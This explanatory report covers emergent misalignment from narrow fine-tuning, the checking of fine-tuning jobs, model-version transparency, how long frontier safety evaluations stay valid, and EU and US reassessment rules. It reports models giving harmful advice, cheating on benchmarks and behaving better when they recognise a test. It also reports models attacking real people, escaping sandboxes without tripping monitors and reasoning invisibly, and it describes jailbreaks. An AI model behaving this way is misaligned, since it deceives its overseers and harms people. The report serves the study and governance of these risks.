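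How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it on the standard questions when the user in the training examples had asked for the code for teaching purposes. Betley's team inferred that the effect depends on whether the examples make the assistant look malicious.

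Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and models trained on any of these sets became broadly misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice in the same fields caused none. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers, instead of showing it examples, also caused misalignment.

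Wang and colleagues traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that resemble characters from the model's early training, especially one they call a toxic persona. Strengthening that pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models, and strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that narrow training brings out a character the model had already learned.

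*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared four models on the same questions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
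| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The two Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on secure code, so comparing them before and after training would exaggerate the effect of the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein instead compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs.

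Smaller models can also become misaligned when trained on bad advice instead of bad code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8 per cent after training on harmful medical data, 34.5 per cent after financial data and 27.3 per cent after sports data.

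Low rates are harder to interpret. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports results for models trained on harmless but unusual preferences. Of their coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were judged misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after training on preferences about toilet humour. An earlier study found 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately bad code. The 2026 paper concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But a few per cent of answers may look misaligned after almost any unusual fine-tuning, which would make a rate of 5 per cent weak evidence of anything broader, though it cannot explain rates of 30 or 40 per cent.

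The experiments with the largest effects also used data designed to be wrong. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from natural, human-written data only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. An honest customer's archive is therefore less likely to cause broad misalignment than these experiments might suggest, though an archive full of outdated or mistaken advice could be a concern.

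### What reduces the effect, and what it can hide

Stopping fine-tuning early can prevent misalignment while keeping most of what the model has learned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during a run of about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8, before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping in time avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. The researchers could not save copies of GPT-4o during training, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of its misalignment with almost no loss of task performance.

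A little further training can appear to repair a misaligned model without fully removing the problem. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a question resembles its old training data.

The researchers first tried diluting the bad data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions. When the instructions asked for an answer formatted like code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when told the user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned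 answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data after the bad data left much less misalignment. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the code-like questions only 0.41 per cent of the time. At that rate, an evaluator who knew exactly which questions to ask but collected only 100 answers would still see no misaligned answers about two times in three. The developer may judge that rate acceptable, but finding no misaligned answers to the standard questions cannot establish how low the rate is.

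### Checking a fine-tuning job

When a provider runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, it can check the training data, the finished model and the later use. OpenAI screened training data for harmful content when it offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Screening can stop a customer who uploads openly dangerous material, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety usually pass because they contain nothing toxic. Bad car advice may also pass, since spotting it takes knowledge of cars, and deliberate misuse can pass too. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's files, which some customers will not accept because of privacy or intellectual property.

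Providers can also add their own safety examples to every fine-tuning job. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 per cent to 31.8 per cent. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to the data lowered the rate only to about 20 to 22 per cent.

Testing the finished model is more direct than estimating the damage from the data. Qi and colleagues recommended giving the model a large set of harmful instructions and withholding it if it failed. Such a test should cover every fine-tuning job, including small ones like Guo and colleagues', which used 100 examples and far less computing power than the indicative threshold in EU guidance on modified models.

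A test of the finished model can miss misbehaviour or raise false alarms. Some misbehaviour may appear only in contexts like the training data, so the tester should include questions in the format of the customer's own examples. As an example of false alarms, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, which an automated judge often marked as unsafe. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would also give a perfect score to a useless model that refuses everything. Seth and colleagues therefore measure refusals on seven sets of harmful requests and separately count refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming.

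Once the model is in use, the provider can screen requests and answers. This can catch a fine-tuned model that openly explains how to do something dangerous, but it is less likely to catch confident but wrong advice, which looks like any other answer. If the customer downloads an open model and trains it on its own computers, the provider can't check any of this. Only whoever did the fine-tuning can then check the model, and Seth and colleagues say they are typically best placed to measure and repair the damage. At a small business like the translation firm, that may be someone who has never tested a model's safety before.

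### Updates that outsiders cannot trace

Providers change models too, and customers may not know when. Abraham and Bucknall measured how well outsiders can follow these changes using public documents and ordinary model access. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, records of changes, retirement policies and whether a safety evaluation identifies the model it tested. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models. They also assessed seven hosts, which run models made by others, on four separate questions.

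The nine providers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. None published enough for an outsider to match the model it serves to a published safety evaluation. Seven publish numerical safety results, but these often refer to a product name rather than a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report, for example, describes "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not state which snapshot produced the results.

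Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it serves is the one it tested, because it names the fixed version it evaluated. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest result from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the served model uses the same weights, hidden instructions and safety filters that Anthropic tested.

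Over nineteen months, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. It recorded them in its public release notes, so a customer who read the notes could follow the changes.

Most providers announce new models and prices reliably. Eight of the nine providers keep a public record of changes, but only two mark the changes that affect safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which model snapshot it uses, so someone who tests the chatbot cannot assume that business customers get the same model.

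The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can affect its answers. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the precision it used. Reliably linking a test to the model a host serves is technically possible. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files themselves, so a customer can check later that it is using an identical copy.

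One person scored all the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed, and small differences in rank mean little. OpenAI has the most points, but Cohere has a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The finding that no provider offers a complete link is more reliable, since the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording a zero. That finding concerns only disclosure, and a low score does not show that a company changed its models in secret.

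Customers and researchers could test for changes themselves, but the terms of six of the nine providers prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose both legal protection for good-faith testing and triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation.

### When the approved version is gone

Suppose the translation firm tests a model on 200 safety warnings, finds the translations accurate and approves it for product manuals. If the firm's software requests a fixed snapshot of the model rather than just a product name, the firm can keep using the model it tested until the provider retires it. Only five of the nine providers in the scorecard documented this option.

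Changing hosts can give a firm more time before it loses access to a model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models about eleven months before AWS was due to do so. The firm would still have to repeat its test after moving, because the new host may use different filters or numerical precision.

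Retiring a model causes more work if the firm has fine-tuned it, because the firm then has to repeat the fine-tuning on a newer model. The old safety results do not carry over, even if the training data is identical. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the same tasks with the same range of settings made one model more harmful on average and another safer.

The firm can prepare by saving its test questions and the answers it approved, and recording the snapshot, host and date. It should run the old and new versions on the same questions while both are still available, because after the retirement date it will have only the saved answers to compare against.

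Contract terms can also change after approval. *Privacy report warns of risks from changing cloud and AI contract terms* (Dino, 2026) describes a report on Ontario's public institutions in which CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, calls this "privacy drift". An institution's agreement with a cloud or AI company usually consists of several linked documents, such as a main contract, a privacy policy and terms for particular services. The company can update these at different times without renegotiating the original agreement.

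The clinic studied Microsoft and Google and found the main causes were new AI features, new regulation and wider rights over data related to users. That data includes records of when and how people use a service, which can reveal personal details even if the company promises not to train AI on users' documents. Two companies are too few to show how common such changes are, but they show how a privacy assessment made at purchase can go out of date while the model stays the same. According to the clinic, Ontario's laws make public institutions responsible for privacy but do not impose matching controls on the vendors that change the terms.

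## How long does a frontier model's pre-release safety evaluation stay valid?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their pre-release evaluations focus on serious harm, for example from a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A customer who requests a fixed snapshot keeps the weights that the developer tested, but the test result can still go out of date because users may later get the model to do more than the testers could with the tools and time they had.

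Neither the law nor the companies' policies set a fixed expiry date for a pre-release safety evaluation. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI comes closest by asking providers for an updated report on their most capable models every six months, with three exceptions.

### Why a result can expire when the weights stay the same

A model's abilities depend partly on scaffolding, the software around it that lets it plan, search the web, run code and check its own work. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the trade association techUK, summarises a 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. UK AISI found that scaffolding remained a key factor in AI progress, and that models with search or code tools were increasingly useful for parts of biological design. A tester who only asks the model questions, without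 scaffolding, would miss these added abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model changed within two weeks. On 18 August 2026, the company warned that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. By 1 September, after further evidence and evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had not yet released Astra, so it could strengthen the safeguards first. If it had learned this after release, customers would already have had the model.

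An old test result can also understate the risk if users have more computation than the testers did. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can tell when one has worked, 100 attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, while a tester who allowed five attempts would have had about a 10 per cent chance. Users can also run many copies together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A safety test of one agent with little computation is poor evidence about a group that large.

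Attackers improve too. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested. Several hours is short compared with the months a model stays on sale, and once someone publishes a method, others can copy it without repeating the work.

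Customers who use a model for something new put it in situations that nobody has tested, which can expose behaviour that the evaluation missed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) reports running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model almost never cheated in most of the test environments, but it cheated often enough in two of them to bring the average to about 10 per cent. Without those two environments, the benchmark would have shown almost no cheating.

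A capability result can also turn out to be too high. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have a dangerous skill that it lacks, so a developer who later finds the flaw has to lower the result.

### Models that recognise tests

UK AISI describes evaluation awareness as a model recognising when it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour as a result. The problem already exists at the time of the test, so it is more a missed risk than drift. But evaluators often learn how large it is only afterwards, and then they have to trust the earlier results less.

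In January 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and gave the early versions' strong awareness of being tested as a reason. The forum post *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports this, citing Anthropic's safety report.

By December, UK AISI had found that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem, that the evaluators were reading it. Both findings appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's research. The 96 per cent figure does not show how often considering the possibility changed the model's behaviour.

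Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal activity in transcripts of automated audits, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. However, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

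In a small experiment, the researcher peralice took one environment in which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time in ordinary use, a test that it recognised as a test would understate that rate nearly fivefold. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and one artificial environment cannot show how large the effect is elsewhere.

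Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. In one set of UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued attempts at sabotage 7 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about these results because models were becoming more aware of being tested and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7's score of zero could mean that it is safer, or that it was better at recognising the test.

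Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model appeared to believe that nothing was real.

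XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The cause matters a lot to anyone relying on the result, because an improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, while one from test awareness may not.

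Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with this problem. They could then look for test awareness that the model does not write down, or suppress that awareness and see how the model's behaviour changes.

If a pre-release result is unreliable, a provider has to depend more on monitoring the model in use, which is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one AI system review another's actions and reasoning text. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this practice depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

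One of those properties is that a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The tested version was also a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that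 needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring still has value, especially against misbehaviour that takes long preparation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI supported the Code and that Meta had refused to sign. The Code's safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under them.

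Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The provider chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. It may define them by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, number of people with access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. If the results are worrying, the provider has to investigate further or run a full assessment. The provider can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

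Under Measure 3.5, the provider must also monitor the model once it is on the market. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who report faults, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The provider must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access may be the most useful part of the Code for a model that doesn't change, because outsiders can keep trying new methods on it. However, the provider doesn't have to give access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

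The Code also calls for providers to plan for evaluations becoming somewhat outdated. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards being bypassed. It gives no figure for the margin.

Before release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the report to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a provider might write that its justification fails if a published jailbreak gets past its biology filter in more than 1 per cent of attempts. Someone can later check whether a condition this specific has been met.

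Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification. It lists five examples:

- one of the conditions stated under Measure 7.2 has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so;
- its use, or the systems it is part of, have changed materially, or will do so;
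- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because testing methods have improved.

The provider should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. But if the provider itself changes the model enough to require an update, it must complete both the update and a full risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

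For its most capable models, a provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report;
- the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified.

The first exception covers many of the cases in which a result goes out of date even though the model has not changed. The table shows how the text seems to apply to each.

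| Change after release | Ground for an update under Measure 7.6 | Is the six-month update due if nothing else has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider adds tools or allows more computation per answer | A material change in capabilities or tools | Yes |
| Users find better ways of prompting | The original assessment was inaccurate | Unclear; it depends on what counts as a changed capability |
| Someone publishes a new jailbreak | A condition stated in the report, or an inaccurate assessment | No |
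| Customers start using the model for a new purpose | A material change in use | No, unless the new use comes with new tools |
| Researchers find that the model recognises its tests | The original assessment was inaccurate | No |

In the last three cases, an update depends on the provider noticing the problem and deciding it is material. The six-month rule works better when small changes add up. The first exception requires that the model has not changed since the last report and does not include the word "materially", so a provider that has made twenty minor improvements cannot rely on the exception.

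The second exception depends on what the provider expects to do within the month, so it could leave a gap if a planned release is delayed. Once the provider releases a better model, the old one may no longer be among its most capable, which would end the six-monthly updates even if thousands of customers still use it.

Serious incidents have firmer deadlines. The provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Separate rules cover high-risk systems built on these models.

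### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to disclose.

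Large developers must review that framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

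New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to the Californian law, including in how it treats modified models. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

Both laws require a new disclosure when the developer changes a model, but neither sets a date by which the developer must retest an unchanged one. If a new jailbreak makes last year's safety report misleading, the developer may have no specific duty to correct the report until an incident occurs.

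### How the companies' own rules compare

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies commonly state when and how often to evaluate models, including after deployment.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic once set numerical thresholds for repeating evaluations, though their later policies work differently. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, or whenever "effective compute" (a measure of training that also counts improvements in algorithms) had grown sixfold. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used six months of progress in fine-tuning and in drawing out a model's abilities, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. These thresholds show roughly how long the two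 companies then thought a result would last.

| Company | Interval | What prompts a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version) | A risk report every three to six months | A model significantly more capable than those in the last report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A decision at least every six months on whether to update reports on its most capable models | New capabilities from further training, riskier integrations, or a move to wider access | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees |
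| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version) | No fixed interval | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's rule is the strongest on timing because a report comes due even if nobody suspects a problem. However, a report on the company's overall risk may not repeat every test on every older model. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests and sets their alarm thresholds low enough to leave time before a model reaches a dangerous level. These tests help more with the next version of a model than with new attacks on the current one.

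Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reassess every six months whether an update is needed. The company also reviews the framework itself at least once a year. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the division of responsibility. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice.

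In November 2026 OpenAI also described a safety review before each expansion of access to a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review must cover both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

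An evaluation that justifies one stage of a model's release does not automatically justify the next, because the risks differ at each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in closed environments without internet access because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Before employees use the model for real work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. In internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations, with outside testers for the most capable models, and reviews the alarms from internal use.

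OpenAI tightened these rules after one of its research models broke out of its test environment in July and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident on 20 September showed why fast intervention matters as well as review. An agent in training used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

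OpenAI reviews a model before each stage, but general release is the last one, so no later stage triggers another review. After general release, OpenAI relies on monitoring, investigations of suspicious accounts and its other rules on updates. It also has not finished the documentation it wants for earlier stages. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases (evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation) as an aspiration.

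### Who decides that a result has expired

Under the Code, the provider is the first to judge whether it has "reasonable grounds" and whether a change is "material". It also chooses the trigger points, the level of risk it will accept and the conditions that would invalidate its argument. The chapter gives examples of material changes but no measurable threshold. In California, too, each large developer writes its own test for a substantial modification.

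Some discretion is hard to avoid, because a regulator cannot list every future attack or tool. But an update may delay the provider's product or lead to expensive new safeguards, so the provider has a reason to find that a change is immaterial. Writing the criteria down beforehand limits its room to do so. CSET points out that providers set their own risk tolerance under the Code but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release.

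Companies have published some revised assessments. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview and includes sections on how people use the model, its ability to keep secrets and reasoning that observers cannot read. OpenAI's reclassification of Astra is another example. Both concerned new models, so they show that companies revise their views as capabilities grow, but not that anyone retests an older, unchanged model because attackers have improved.

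The public sees little of the updates that providers make under EU rules. A provider must give the AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of confirming it, and include a dated list of changes. But CSET notes that providers have to publish summaries only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce that risk. A provider that has published no updates may therefore still have made some.

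The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December, neither it nor California had publicly announced a penalty for failing to re-evaluate a model. Providers' continuing obligations include firm deadlines for reporting incidents and, under the Code, for regular reports on models that keep changing. Re-evaluation of an unchanged model depends mostly on the provider's willingness to question its own earlier result.

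Outside assessors could make that judgement more independent. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot that places assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot is voluntary. It would help most with expired results if the assessors could choose an older model that is still on sale, test it with current methods and publish what they found.

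## When does EU law require an AI system to be assessed again?

After a substantial modification to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment used to approve it. This rule does not apply yet, because lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Few AI systems have to be reassessed just because time has passed. If an outside inspection body certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk uses, and renewing it requires a reassessment. But the AI Act mostly reserves outside inspection for biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, carries out its own assessment, which has no expiry date.

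### How a change reopens an assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. A provider can apply the definition as a series of questions:

1. Has the system changed since it went on the market or into use?
2. Did the first conformity assessment foresee or plan for the change? If so, the provider can go ahead without a new one.
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight?
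4. Does the change alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed?

An unplanned change is a substantial modification if the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The provider may not have to repeat the whole assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product-safety law, and the official guide to that law lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

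"Affect" is the hardest word in the definition to interpret. Almost any retraining changes a system's accuracy slightly, so a literal reading would require a new assessment nearly every time. CERRE suggests that the Commission look for new functions that add risk, or significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. It points to draft Commission guidance on a similar rule in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test in that guidance is whether a software update creates new risks or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones.

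Article 43(4) sets out the exemption for planned changes to systems that keep learning after their release. The provider must decide on the changes by the first assessment and describe them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might plan to retrain its system every month and promise at least 90 per cent accuracy for every group of applicants. If one retraining leaves a group at 88 per cent, the exemption does not cover that retraining.

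Providers can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more testing at the start but allows more changes later. A provider might be tempted to write a plan that covers almost anything, and if it assesses its own system, no outside inspector reads the plan before the product goes on sale.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(b), a customer or other third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. Under Article 25(1)(c), the same happens if they change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. In either case, they must carry out the conformity assessment.

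The translation firm that started screening asylum interviews becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), even if it hasn't changed any code. It has to assess the system before the authority uses it.

The firm may need help from the original provider, which knows how the system was built and tested, and Article 25(2) requires that provider to cooperate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also makes failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores such a ban could have a legal duty to assess a system whose documentation it cannot get.

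The original provider may also never hear about the change. CERRE finds no direct duty on customers to tell the provider about a modification, and notes that a company serving many customers through an automated interface may be unable to follow what they all do.

### What providers and deployers must monitor

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. Much of the data has to come from customers.

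Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Deployers have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, so a reviewer who arrives after a year may find that the first six months of logs have been deleted.

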